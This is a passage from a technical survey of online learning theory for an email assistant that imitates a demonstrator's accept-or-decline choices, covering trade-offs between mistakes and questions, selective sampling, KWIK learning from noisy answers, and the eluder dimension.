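An abstention settles one feature, because the label shows whether that feature matters. A mistaken acceptance settles at least two, because all the undecided features in that invitation must be irrelevant. With n features, a learner that makes M mistakes therefore abstains at most n − 2M times, and M is at most n/2. With 20 features, an assistant that makes four mistakes asks at most 12 questions, and one that makes none asks at most 20. Mistakes and abstentions never total more than n, so if a question is less harmful than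 a mistake, this algorithm's worst case is better than n mistakes.

A second algorithm also tracks pairs of features in which at least one is relevant. It makes at most n/3 mistakes and abstains at most 3n/2 − 3M times. There are infinitely many linear rules, so for these Sayedi and colleagues estimate each side's share of the version space by random sampling instead of counting. This works if no input lies too close to the boundary between accept and decline.

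Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning disjunctions over n features that makes at most εn mistakes, for any fixed fraction ε. Its abstentions grow only in proportion to n, although the constant rises extremely fast as ε shrinks. They also prove that if mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n, abstentions must grow faster than any power of n. A fixed allowance of mistakes is therefore not enough when there are many features, and the allowance has to grow almost in proportion to n. Another of their algorithms comes within a factor of log log n of this limit on mistakes, with on the order of n² log log n abstentions.

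### The extended Littlestone dimension

The number of rules in a class is a poor guide to its difficulty. With one mistake allowed, a million singletons require no questions, while a million thresholds can force a total of 1,413 mistakes and abstentions. Zhang and Chaudhuri developed an exact measure of difficulty by extending the tree of inputs that defines the Littlestone dimension.

In their extended mistake tree, each input has one branch for each label, and every path ends at a rule that agrees with the labels along it. Each branch has a solid edge for a mistake, and one of the two branches also has a dashed edge for an abstention. The adversary starts with the input at the top. If the learner answers, the adversary declares the other label correct and follows that label's solid edge. If the learner abstains, the adversary reveals the label on the dashed edge and follows that edge. The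 learner therefore makes a mistake or abstains at every step down the tree.

A tree guarantees m steps against k permitted mistakes if every path from top to bottom with at most k solid edges has length at least m. The extended Littlestone dimension for k mistakes is the largest m that any tree for the class guarantees.

Their example has four thresholds. Suppose the demonstrator accepts meetings of up to one, two, three or four hours, and the assistant doesn't know which. The tree starts with a two-hour meeting. If the demonstrator declines it, only the one-hour limit remains. If the demonstrator accepts, the next question is a three-hour meeting. Declining that leaves the two-hour limit, and accepting it leads to a four-hour meeting, which separates the last two rules. The dashed edges represent "accept". A learner that may not make mistakes has to abstain three times, so the dimension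 for k = 0 is 3.

With one permitted mistake, this tree no longer guarantees three steps. The learner can accept the two-hour meeting, and if the adversary calls that wrong, only the one-hour limit remains. The adversary does better by starting with a three-hour meeting, because either label leaves two rules, which is enough for a second step. The dimension is 2 for both k = 1 and k = 2, and for k = 2 it equals the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

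Whenever the surviving rules disagree, Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm chooses whichever of accept, decline and ⊥ gives the smallest worst-case dimension. It calculates this dimension for the rules that would remain after each response, with one fewer mistake permitted if an answer proves wrong.

To see why this is optimal, let the current dimension be m, and suppose every response could leave a dimension of at least m. If abstaining could do so, the rules that give one of the labels, say "accept", must have dimension at least m with all k mistakes still available. If answering "accept" could also do so, the rules that give "decline" must have dimension at least m with k − 1 mistakes available. The adversary could then join the trees for these two sets under the current input, with the dashed edge towards "accept", and guarantee m + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that the dimension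 was m. The algorithm's choice therefore lowers the dimension with every mistake or abstention, so it takes at most m steps. The adversary can force m steps on any deterministic learner that keeps to k mistakes by following the best tree.

Computing the dimension is probably intractable. Zhang and Chaudhuri's *A Potential-based Framework for Online Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* instead uses a weighted vote of the rules, which has similar guarantees.

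### When an allowance saves nothing

The dimension also covers infinite classes, where a few mistakes may not help at all. Suppose the demonstrator declines all strangers except at most three, and any number of strangers may write. Zhang and Chaudhuri's result for such classes implies that a learner allowed three mistakes never needs to abstain, while one allowed two may have to abstain without limit. After two mistakes, there could still be a third exception, so the learner has to ask about every new sender.

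No finite allowance of mistakes is enough if the limit on meeting length can be any real number. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, notes that a learner allowed to abstain cannot learn even intervals on a line when the inputs are fully adversarial.

Such classes become learnable if the adversary can only add inputs to a random stream and abstentions on those additions aren't counted. Yu and Blanchard proved that, for any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can still force either on the order of T^α mistakes or on the order of T^(1−α) counted abstentions over T rounds. A learner that knows the distribution of the random inputs can do much better. For a class with VC dimension 1, Blanchard and colleagues guarantee at most 32 mistakes and, on average, at most two counted abstentions over 10,000 rounds.

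### If nobody reports the mistake

In all of these results, the learner finds out when it has made a mistake, but an unattended assistant doesn't. If the algorithm with a million rules and one permitted mistake runs without this feedback, each abstention still eliminates at least 1,000 rules. But a wrong answer no longer reduces the version space to the minority, so the assistant can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. It also can't detect that it has used up its allowance, so it never switches to enumeration. Once fewer than 2,000 rules remain, no minority can reach 1,000, and the assistant stops asking altogether, which the demonstrator could easily mistake for a sign that it has learned her rule.

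With singletons, such as the one former student among 5,000 senders, the saving disappears. An assistant that isn't told about its mistakes can decline each sender once without asking, but declining the same sender twice risks two mistakes. To guarantee at most one mistake, it may have to ask about 4,999 senders, as many as if it were allowed none.

Blanchard and colleagues studied the opposite restriction, in which the learner sees labels only after it answers. Against an adversary that fixes its injections in advance, their guarantee worsens by only a constant factor. Their learner updates its version space only after mistakes, so it relies on labels that an unattended imitator doesn't get.

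The demonstrator can supply these corrections by auditing the assistant's replies. If she checks every reply and reports each error before the next message, the original bounds hold in full. She can stay silent about correct replies, as with the halving algorithm. If she checks once a week and fifty invitations arrive in that time, one permitted mistake can become fifty. The assistant could prevent this by answering at most one invitation a week on which its rules disagree and forwarding the rest of those invitations to her, but it would then ask more questions.

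She could also check a random 5 percent of replies as they go out. She would catch one mistake in twenty on average, so the assistant could make an average of twenty mistakes for each one it is allowed. With a million rules and an allowance of three, it would still ask at most 126 questions, but it might make 60 mistakes on average. She would also have to keep checking for as long as its rules could disagree.

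The spot-check guarantee from Gangrade and colleagues holds even if no rule answers every input correctly, but it is much weaker when there are many rules. Their learner may follow any surviving rule instead of the majority, and its mistake bound grows slightly faster than the number of rules. With 1,024 rules, 5 percent checks and 95 percent confidence, the bound is nearly two million mistakes, which is too high to be useful for an ordinary inbox.

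Some classes need no audit even when the demonstrator notices only wrong acceptances, the one-sided feedback called apple tasting. The first disjunction algorithm errs only by accepting meetings she would have declined, so its guarantee holds if she reports those. The corresponding algorithm for conjunctions would still need an audit, because it errs only by declining meetings she wanted.

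## How can a learner answer every time and still pay for few labels?

An assistant that nobody corrects can repeat a mistake forever unless it sometimes asks about messages it would otherwise answer alone. Label-efficient prediction and selective sampling are settings for studying how often it must ask. In both, the learner always predicts, and a wrong prediction counts against it even if it doesn't query the label. The bounds therefore include mistakes that nobody notices, and the queries let the learner check some of its predictions.

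### Asking at random

Helmbold and Panizza (1997) introduced label-efficient prediction in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*. Their learner consults N advisers, each of which predicts every label, and can assume that one of them is always right. The advisers could be the hypotheses in a class that contains the true rule. Helmbold and Panizza don't count a wrong prediction as a mistake if the learner queries that label, because the learner could wait for the label before acting. For the email assistant, such a query means forwarding the message instead of replying.

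They first show that a learner must either query nearly N labels or let its mistakes grow with the number of rounds, T. An adversary has one adviser say "accept" and all the others "decline", and repeats this advice until the learner asks. If the learner is certain to ask eventually, the label is "decline", which eliminates only one adviser. If the learner might never ask, the label is "accept", and a learner that follows the majority can keep making the same mistake.

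A simple method follows the majority of the surviving advisers and, whenever they disagree, asks for the label with a fixed probability p. As with the halving algorithm, queries can reveal at most log₂N wrong predictions. For each one revealed, an average of 1/p − 1 others go unseen. With 1,024 advisers and p at 3 percent, the assistant averages at most 323 mistakes, and at most 300 questions over 10,000 messages. Helmbold and Panizza's lower bound for that many queries is 7 mistakes, so the simple method may be far from the best.

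The improved method bases the chance of asking for a label on how the advisers split. If a lone dissenter is right, one label identifies it, so the learner can check such cases less often. To keep the same limit of 323 mistakes, the learner asks for a label with probability 3 percent when the advisers split evenly, but only 0.3 percent when one of 1,024 disagrees with the rest.

### When every adviser makes mistakes

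Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, dropped the assumption of a perfect adviser. The labels can form any sequence at all, and the learner tries to keep its regret relative to the best single adviser small. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book *Prediction, Learning, and Games* sets out the algorithm. Suppose the assistant expects T = 10,000 messages and can afford about m = 1,000 queries. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1, and each message takes three steps:

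1. The assistant picks an adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and gives that adviser's answer.
2. It queries the label with probability m/T, here 10 percent, whatever the message is.
3. If it queries, it charges each adviser that was wrong 1/(10 percent) = 10 mistakes, and multiplies that adviser's weight by e^(−10η), where η is a small learning rate.

Dividing by the query probability makes an adviser's expected charge equal to its actual loss. An adviser that errs on a message has a 10 percent chance of a charge of 10 and is otherwise charged nothing, so its expected charge is 1. With 1,024 advisers, the recommended η is about 0.012, and each charge of 10 removes about 11 percent of an adviser's weight.

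The expected regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT²/(2m). The first term comes from starting with no information about the advisers, and the second comes from the noise in the charges. The recommended η makes them equal, which gives a bound of T√(2 ln N/m). In the example, each term is 589 and the total is 1,177, or about 12 extra mistakes per hundred messages. Halving the bound takes four times as many queries.

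The average regret per round, √(2 ln N/m), depends on the number of queries but not on the length of the stream. To come within 5 percentage points of the best of 1,024 advisers, the assistant needs about 5,500 queries, whether it handles ten thousand messages or ten million.

No other method can beat this by more than a constant factor. Suppose there are two advisers, one that always accepts and one that always declines. The adversary secretly picks one of the two answers and makes it correct with probability 1/2 + 1/(4√m) in each round. After m labels, any learner still has at least a 28 percent chance of favoring the wrong answer, so its regret is at least 0.14T/√m, which is 44 in the example. The upper bound for two advisers is about eight times as high. For larger N, the lower bound also grows like T√(log N/m).

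The coin toss in the second step is essential. If an adversary could predict when the learner would look, it could make the favored answer right then and wrong at all other times. The proof therefore assumes that the label is fixed before the learner tosses the coin.

These bounds limit the regret on average over the coin tosses. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove a bound that holds with any chosen probability. At 95 percent, that bound is 8,047 extra mistakes in the example, which is a weak guarantee for 10,000 messages.

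Queries can become very rare as the stream grows. If the learner knows T in advance, its expected average regret tends to zero as long as m increases without limit, however slowly. A learner that doesn't know T can divide the stream into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … messages and make a few queries in each, since there are only about log₂T blocks. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the average regret tends to zero with probability 1 if the number of queries grows faster than log T · log log T. For a million messages, that product is about 86 (with logarithms to base 2). But the result applies only in the long run, and with 86 queries and 1,024 advisers, the bound on average regret is still 40 percentage points.

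None of this requires realizability. The demonstrator may contradict herself, and every adviser may be poor, although matching the best adviser then achieves little. But the algorithm's query rate doesn't depend on its uncertainty. It queries just as often when all the advisers agree, and those labels are wasted because they can't change the advisers' relative weights.

*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) describes a learner that asks for labels more often when its weighted advisers disagree. Its expected regret has the same bound as if it saw every label. If one adviser's error rate is lower than the others' by Δ, the learner needs on the order of √T/Δ² labels over T messages. With a million messages and a lead of 20 percentage points, that is about 25,000 labels, apart from constant factors. When no adviser has a clear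 lead, the learner may have to ask for labels on a fixed share of all messages. The lower bound above implies that any learner with equally low regret would have to do the same.

### Asking where the surviving rules disagree

Selective sampling began with a different method for choosing queries, known as CAL, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. As Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019) describe it in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, the learner queries a label only if the input falls in the region of disagreement, where the surviving rules give different answers. A related method, query by committee, compares a few randomly chosen surviving rules instead of all of them.

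CAL makes the same choices as the enumeration algorithm for KWIK, so under realizability it makes no mistakes. Only the analysis differs, because it assumes random inputs, as the earlier estimate for limits on meeting length did. In *Always Asking for Labels is Optimal (in a well-studied setting)*, Banerjee, Halpern and Peters extend the analysis to linear rules with d features. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the boundary passes through its center, CAL makes on the order of d^(3/2) · log T queries. Some other algorithms need only about d · log T · log log T queries, but most of them make mistakes. For any algorithm, the total number of mistakes and queries is at least on the order of log T.

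CAL can query every label even when inputs are random, as Banerjee and colleagues show with an example. Each input is a point (z, 1/z) on a two-branched curve, with z drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, and the true rule accepts the points with positive z. Because each branch bends away from the other, a straight line can always misclassify one accepted point while classifying all the others correctly. Every new point might therefore be the sole exception, so CAL has to query its label. Yet the class has a VC dimension of only 3, so a learner that tolerates a 5 percent error rate needs a fixed number of labels, however long the stream.

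Allowing mistakes saves far fewer questions when the assistant is learning a limit on meeting length. Suppose it stops asking after 1,000 of 10,000 random invitations and from then on follows any limit that fits the answers so far. It may make up to 18 mistakes on average in the remaining 9,000. If it instead kept asking when unsure, it would make no mistakes and ask fewer than five more questions on average.

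In *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling*, Hanneke and Yang (2021) study the optimal trade-off curve between queries and mistakes as T grows, for independent random inputs. They analyze classes with finite VC dimension in general and construct examples that show the curve's properties. Theorists had studied pool-based active learning far more. In that setting, a learner chooses which examples to have labeled from a fixed unlabeled collection and makes no predictions until it has finished.

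### Asking near the boundary

CAL fails if the demonstrator is inconsistent, because one unusual answer can permanently eliminate the best rule. A perceptron keeps one weight for each feature of a message instead of eliminating rules. Its score for a message is the sum of the weights of the features that are present. It accepts if the score is positive and declines if it is negative. A score near zero means the message is close to the boundary between the two answers.

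In *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006) have the perceptron ask for a label with probability b/(b + |score|), where b is a positive constant. With b at 0.5, it always asks when the score is 0, asks half the time at 0.5 and asks one time in ten at 4.5. It adjusts its weights towards the right answer only when a label shows that its prediction was wrong.

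With a suitable b, the learner has the same bound on expected mistakes as a perceptron that sees every label, on any sequence of inputs and labels. Suppose each message is a vector of length at most 1, and some linear rule through the origin separates accepted from declined messages, with every message at least 0.1 from the boundary. The bound for both learners is then 1/0.1² = 100 mistakes.

The proof depends on a cancellation. For separable data, the corrections draw on a fixed budget, 50 in this example. A mistake that the learner sees uses b + |score| of the budget, so a confident mistake uses more. The learner sees that mistake with probability b/(b + |score|). The product of the two is b, whatever the score. Mistakes therefore use an average of b = 0.5 each, counting those the learner never sees, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 50/0.5 = 100. Helmbold and Panizza's method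 follows the same logic, since the learner seldom checks its confident answers but learns more when one of them proves wrong.

In experiments on real text, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni found that their algorithms performed about as well as fully supervised versions while using substantially fewer labels. But their theory doesn't limit the number of queries in advance, and the perceptron requests a label almost every time if the scores stay near zero.

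*Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2012) bounds both regret and queries by assuming more about the labels. An adversary may still choose each input based on everything the learner has done. But the demonstrator answers at random, and the probability of "accept" minus the probability of "decline" is a fixed linear function of the input. The size of this difference is the margin. If she accepts a certain kind of meeting 75 percent of the time, its margin is 50 percent.

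Their learner estimates the linear function by regularized least squares, which minimizes the squared error on the labels it has queried plus a penalty on large weights. For each new input, it calculates how far its estimate could be from the true value. It queries only if this possible error is at least as large as the estimate's absolute value, because it then can't tell which answer is likelier. The possible error is large for inputs unlike those it has asked about, and shrinks roughly like 1/√k after k queries about the same kind of meeting. A margin of 10 percent therefore takes about 25 times as many queries as a margin of 50 percent.

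The constants in the analysis are large. If every message were for the same kind of meeting, with a margin of 50 percent, the assistant would ask roughly 1,600 times before it answered by itself, using the threshold at 95 percent confidence. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) extends margin-based querying to nonlinear functions and to more than two actions.

Dekel and colleagues also consider several demonstrators, each with an unknown area of expertise. In their example, a search company wants to know whether "kings.nhl.com" is a good match for the query "nhl new york team". A hockey fan knows that New York's team is the Rangers, but someone else may confidently give the wrong answer. The learner therefore estimates who is an expert on which kind of input from the consistency of their labels, instead of asking how sure they are. Its regret is measured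 against the experts' answers. One version of the algorithm queries either everyone or no one, and a second queries only the apparent experts on the input. Because the learner treats consistency as evidence of expertise, a person who always makes the same error about hockey could pass for an expert on it.

### How close calls determine the number of queries

When the demonstrator's answers are noisy, the number of queries depends largely on how often she is nearly undecided. Theorists describe this with two conditions on the margin. The hard-margin condition, also called the Massart condition, requires every input to have a margin of at least some fixed γ > 0. With γ at 20 percent, she gives her likelier answer at least 60 percent of the time on every message. The Tsybakov condition allows margins arbitrarily close to zero, but the share of inputs with a margin below t must be at most proportional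 to t^κ, for some exponent κ. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a tenth of messages have margins below 10 percent, and κ is 1. A larger κ means that small margins are rarer.

A rough calculation shows how κ affects the number of queries. For a small margin t, the learner may have to ask about every message with a margin below t, which is on the order of T · t^κ messages. For the rest, on the order of 1/t² queries are enough to identify the likelier answer. The two amounts are equal when t = T^(−1/(2 + κ)), and each is then T^(2/(2 + κ)). With a million messages and κ = 1, t is 1 percent, and the learner makes about 10,000 queries on messages with margins below t and about 10,000 on the rest, ignoring constant factors.

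Huang and colleagues prove a bound with this exponent for random inputs and any class of finite VC dimension d, provided the class contains the rule that always gives the likelier answer. They write the exponent in terms of α = κ/(1 + κ), with α = 1 for a hard margin. Their algorithm adapts CAL to noise by querying labels in fixed-size batches and, after each batch, discarding only the rules that have made clearly more errors than the best one. It then asks about a message only if the remaining rules disagree on its label.

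| Condition on close calls | Growth in queries, ignoring logarithms except in the last row | Increase when the stream grows from 1 million to 100 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 (no limit on close calls) | T | 100 times |
| κ = 1 | T^(2/3) | about 22 times |
| κ = 2 | T^(1/2) | 10 times |
| Hard margin | log² T | less than 2 times |

The full bound also contains a factor of d · log² T. For a million messages, log² T is about 190, so for κ = 1 the bound exceeds the number of messages. The bound describes how queries grow on long streams, but it can't be used to predict how many an ordinary inbox will need. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the exponent while keeping regret bounded.

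Their learner's expected regret, measured against the rule that always gives the likelier answer, stays below half a mistake however long the stream. If every margin is at least 20 percent, the learner therefore departs from that rule fewer than 2.5 times on average. It can still differ from the demonstrator's actual reply whenever she gives her less likely answer. The conditions also assume that her inconsistency is a fixed probability for each input, and real people may not err in this way.

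A selective sampler can also learn more from each label when there are fewer close calls. *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling*, by Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, compares a selective sampler with a version of the same algorithm that queries every label. The selective sampler's error rate falls faster per label once κ, which is larger when close calls are rarer, exceeds about 0.73. This advantage becomes exponential as κ grows towards a hard margin.

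### When the exception writes

KWIK guarantees that, with high probability, every answer it gives is accurate. Most of the learners in this section, unlike CAL, guarantee only a limit on their total or average errors, so those errors can fall on any message.

Suppose the demonstrator with one former student among the strangers has 1,024 possible senders, with a rule for each. When the student first writes, CAL forwards the message, as it would for almost any new sender. The forecaster that queries at random forwards it with probability 10 percent, the same as any other message. A perceptron that has learned to decline strangers might give it a score of −4.5, and would then also forward it with probability 10 percent. The least-squares sampler would probably forward it if it treats each sender as a separate feature, but it would forward messages from strangers who hadn't written before for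 the same reason.

Helmbold and Panizza's improved method asks least often, because only one rule in 1,024 outputs "accept". At a query probability of 0.3 percent, the assistant would decline an average of about 320 invitations from the student before first asking about one. The method's limit of 323 expected mistakes would still hold.

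## How can a learner come to know a probability from noisy answers?

Suppose the demonstrator accepts the same weekly invitation 70 percent of the time, depending on moods and deadlines that the assistant can't observe. No single answer is right every week, so an assistant that imitates her has to learn that probability. But each query returns only one action, accept or decline.

KWIK's definition allows the correct value h*(x) to be a probability. When the learner abstains, it observes 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. It never observes the probability itself, yet every prediction it makes must be within ε of it. Realizability now means that some function in the hypothesis class gives the exact probability for every input.

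### Counting answers

The coin-learning algorithm of Li and colleagues handles a single kind of input. It abstains a fixed number of times, B, and from then on outputs the share of 1s it observed. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it gives a chance of at most 2e^(−2Bε²) that the estimate is off by more than ε. This falls to δ when

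B = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, B is 200 × ln 200, or 1,060 questions after rounding up. At one invitation a week, asking them all would take about twenty years. If the demonstrator could state her probability, one question would be enough. The formula is not very wasteful, since a normal approximation still gives about 660 questions when her probability is one half.

Improving accuracy takes far more questions than improving confidence. Halving ε to 0.025 raises the number of questions to 4,239, while cutting δ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent raises it only to 1,981. The number doesn't depend on the probability itself, so learning that a demonstrator chooses an action 50 percent of the time takes no more questions than learning that they always choose it.

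### More senders and more actions

If the probability differs from sender to sender, the assistant can run one coin learner for each. With fifty senders, each learner's failure probability must be at most δ/50, so each needs 1,843 answers and together they need 92,150. If ten yes-or-no features describe a message and each combination has its own probability, there are 1,024 kinds of message and the total is about 2.5 million answers.

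Extra actions add far fewer questions. Suppose the demonstrator can also propose another time or ask for an agenda, which makes four possible actions and, for fifty senders, 200 probabilities to estimate. Each reply shows which of the four actions she took, so it counts as an observation for all four probabilities for that sender. The assistant therefore needs only 2,120 replies per sender, or 106,000 in all, rather than the 424,000 obtained by adding up the bounds of 200 separate coin learners.

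### Sharing answers between inputs

To avoid learning each kind of message separately, the learner has to assume that their probabilities are related. A common assumption is that the probability of "accept" minus the probability of "decline" is a linear function of d features. Without noise, a KWIK learner for linear functions abstains at most d times, because it answers the rest by combining stored values.

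Noise makes such combinations unreliable. Suppose the learner has observed values for the inputs [1, 0] and [1, 0.1], and the new input is [0, 1], which is ten times the difference between them. If the observed values are each off by 0.5 in opposite directions, the computed value is off by 10. So the learner can't predict the new value accurately, even though the new input is a combination of the old ones, as the noise-free rule requires.

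Li and colleagues describe an algorithm by Strehl and Littman that answers only if enough earlier samples lie close to the new input and those samples are suitable for a least-squares estimate. Otherwise it abstains. Its bound on abstentions is on the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. With ten features and ε at 0.1, which corresponds to 5 percentage points in the probability of "accept", d³/ε⁴ is 10 million, compared with 10 abstentions in the noise-free case.

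In 2008, no bound was known for finding a point from noisy distances. Li and colleagues left open whether any general method could make a KWIK learner built for noise-free answers work with noisy ones.

### Choosing between theories of the demonstrator

The union algorithm for combining KWIK learners removes any learner that gives a wrong answer. With noisy labels, no single reply can prove a learner wrong. If one learner gives "accept" a probability of 30 percent and another gives it 70 percent, either reply is consistent with both estimates.

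The noisy union algorithm instead compares squared errors over many replies. If the demonstrator accepts, the first learner's squared error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the second's is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If she declines, the two errors swap. If the true probability that she accepts is 70 percent, the second learner's error averages 0.21 per reply and the first's averages 0.37. The gap between their total errors therefore tends to widen, although each refusal adds more to the second learner's total than to the first's.

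For two learners, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs each learner with a stricter accuracy of ε/4 and a failure probability of δ/3.
2. If either learner abstains, the algorithm abstains and passes the reply to whichever learners abstained.
3. If their predictions differ by at most ε, it outputs the average. The better learner is within ε/4 of the truth and the average is within ε/2 of that learner, so the output is accurate enough.
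4. If they differ by more than ε, it abstains and adds each learner's squared error to a running total. After enough of these disagreements, it drops the learner with the larger total.

The chance of dropping the better of two learners by mistake shrinks as the sum of the squared differences between their predictions grows. When the predictions are 40 percentage points apart, 286 replies bring the bound on this chance down to a third of 1 percent. When they are 5 points apart, reaching the same bound can take 18,253 replies.

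A designer can also use this algorithm with k fully specified policies, one of which gives the demonstrator's exact probabilities, by treating each policy as a learner that never abstains. The bound is then of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ), which grows slightly faster than the number of policies. Enumeration had the same weakness without noise, and here eliminating a policy also takes many replies instead of one.

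### Can a selective sampler satisfy KWIK?

The first open problem in the 2008 paper was whether selective samplers, which limit mistakes only in expectation, could be modified to meet KWIK's requirements. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009) nearly did this for linear functions in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, with an algorithm called BBQ ("bound on bias query").

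BBQ fits a regularized least-squares estimate to the labels it has queried. The estimate's error comes from random noise in the labels and from regularization, which biases the weights towards zero. Both errors are limited by r, a number that measures how poorly the queried inputs cover the new one. After k queries about one kind of message, r is 1/(k + 2) for another message of that kind and 1/2 for a message unlike any before it. The basic version of BBQ queries whenever r exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

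The parametric version takes ε and δ as inputs and queries whenever its error bound can't guarantee an accuracy of ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is within ε of the true value on every input it doesn't query, as KWIK requires. It makes on the order of d/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues state that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The learner can't make all its queries at the start, because an adversary could fill that period with uninformative inputs.

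BBQ still falls short of the KWIK definition in two ways. The first is that its number of queries grows slowly with the length of the run, whereas KWIK's bound depends only on ε, δ and the class. BBQ divides its total failure probability among all the rounds, with δ/(t(t + 1)) for round t, so it needs slightly more evidence as the run goes on. If every message were of the same kind, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, BBQ would ask about roughly the first 4,500 messages and about 2,100 more by the millionth. The coin learner stops asking after 1,060 queries because it fixes its estimate once.

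The more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only inputs fixed in advance. The proof requires the choice of queries to be independent of the noise in the labels, which can fail if later inputs depend on earlier replies. Li and colleagues designed KWIK for such cases, and Strehl and Littman's weaker bound covers them.

Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2010), in *Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers*, removed this restriction but gave a different guarantee, which is that with high probability their sampler predicts the likelier answer on every input it doesn't query. Like the 2012 sampler, it queries only if it can't tell which answer is likelier. But if the demonstrator is equally likely to give either answer to a kind of message, the sampler keeps asking about that kind indefinitely.

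| Learner | May inputs depend on earlier replies? | Guarantee when it doesn't ask | Order of queries, ignoring logarithms | With d = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strehl and Littman | Yes | Estimate within ε | d³/ε⁴ | 10,000,000 |
| Parametric BBQ | No | Estimate within ε | d/ε² | 1,000 |
| Dekel and colleagues | Yes | Likelier answer | d²/ε², plus all inputs with margin up to ε | 10,000 plus close calls |

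The analysis by Dekel and colleagues also suggests a rule closer to KWIK, which is to query whenever the sampler's calculated limit on its own error exceeds ε. The limit holds even if inputs depend on earlier replies, so the learner would be accurate on every input it didn't query. Their bound on the sum of the squared limits implies that it would make on the order of d²/ε² queries, with no extra term for inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. The number of queries would still depend on the length of the run, but only logarithmically.

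In *Better Algorithms for Selective Sampling*, Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi (2011) dropped the assumption that the learner knows how large the true weights can be. They noted that the linear model can approximate any probability that varies continuously with the input, given a rich enough set of derived features. In some of their experiments, Dekel and colleagues' sampler queried every label for a long period at the start.

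The constants in these bounds may be pessimistic. When Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues ran parametric BBQ on 10,000 artificial examples with two features, its largest error stayed below ε at every setting they tried. They called the algorithm "dramatically underconfident" because it was much more accurate than its error bound implied.

### Knowing the likelier answer is not enough

Later work has mostly tried to predict the likelier answer. The learner in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* estimates a probability for each action but always takes the likeliest one, and its regret is measured against a policy that does the same. If the demonstrator accepts 70 percent of the time, this learner always accepts. It agrees with her reply 70 percent of the time, whereas an assistant that accepted at random with probability 70 percent would agree only 58 percent of the time.

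The random assistant still imitates her better over a year. If she declines three meetings in ten to keep some afternoons free, an assistant that always accepts gives the answer she is more likely to give each time, but it leaves her no free afternoons.

Recent work on abstention, such as *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), also studies learners that predict labels. Montasser allows arbitrary labels, but judges the learner by how many wrong answers it gives compared with the best rule in the class. The assistant could not learn from such guarantees whether she accepts 55 percent of the time or 95 percent.

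### Actions rarer than ε

An estimate can be within ε of every probability and still give zero to an action the demonstrator sometimes takes. Suppose she telephones the sender in 3 percent of cases. With ε at 5 percent, an estimate of zero counts as accurate. Lowering ε to 1 percent rules that out but takes 25 times as many questions, 26,492 for each kind of message. Even then, an estimate of zero is acceptable for anything she does less than 1 percent of the time, and the same is true at any positive ε for actions with probability below ε.

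The coin learner often does better than its guarantee. Among 1,060 replies, it would see about 32 telephone calls, enough to estimate their probability well. But an action that she takes once in 10,000 cases has only a 10 percent chance of appearing in those replies. The guarantee also allows a learner to make the opposite error and give a probability of up to 5 percent to something she would never do. Counting replies can't produce this error, because the count would be zero, but a regression that generalizes from other messages can.

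Such errors add up. Over 100 messages, a demonstrator who telephones in 3 percent of cases does so at least once with probability 95 percent, but an assistant that estimates this probability as zero never telephones. An assistant that gives a forbidden action a probability of 5 percent takes it at least once in 100 messages with probability 99 percent. Errors in common actions also accumulate, though more slowly relative to chance. If the demonstrator accepts half of a thousand invitations and the assistant accepts 55 percent, it accepts about 50 more than she would, roughly three times the standard deviation of her own total.

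A learner can keep the whole run close to hers by dividing the permitted difference equally among the steps. For a total of 5 percent over 100 messages with two possible answers, ε must be 0.05 percent at each step, and the coin learner needs 10.6 million replies for each kind of message. This number of replies grows with the square of the length of the run, which is one reason to limit the sum of the errors directly, as a Bayesian imitator does, instead of requiring the same accuracy at every step.

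## What decides how often a learner has to ask?

When Li and colleagues introduced KWIK, they had a separate argument for each class. They asked whether a class has some "dimension" that determines its KWIK bound, as the Littlestone dimension determines its mistake bound. Without noise, the eluder dimension does this. Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced it in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* for a different problem, in which an agent picks actions with unknown rewards and sees only the reward of the action it picks.

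### The eluder dimension

Let h* be the true rule. An eluder sequence is a list of inputs such that, for each one, some rule in H agrees with h* on all the earlier inputs but disagrees with it on this one, so even a learner that knows every earlier label can't deduce the next. The eluder dimension of H is the length of the longest such sequence, for the worst choice of h*. Russo and Van Roy explain the name by imagining an "eluder" who wants to present poorly understood inputs for as long as possible.

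In the example of one former student among 5,000 senders, the eluder presents the 4,999 strangers one at a time. When each stranger appears, the rule that says that sender is the student still fits every earlier label. After the last stranger, only one rule remains, so the eluder dimension is 4,999.

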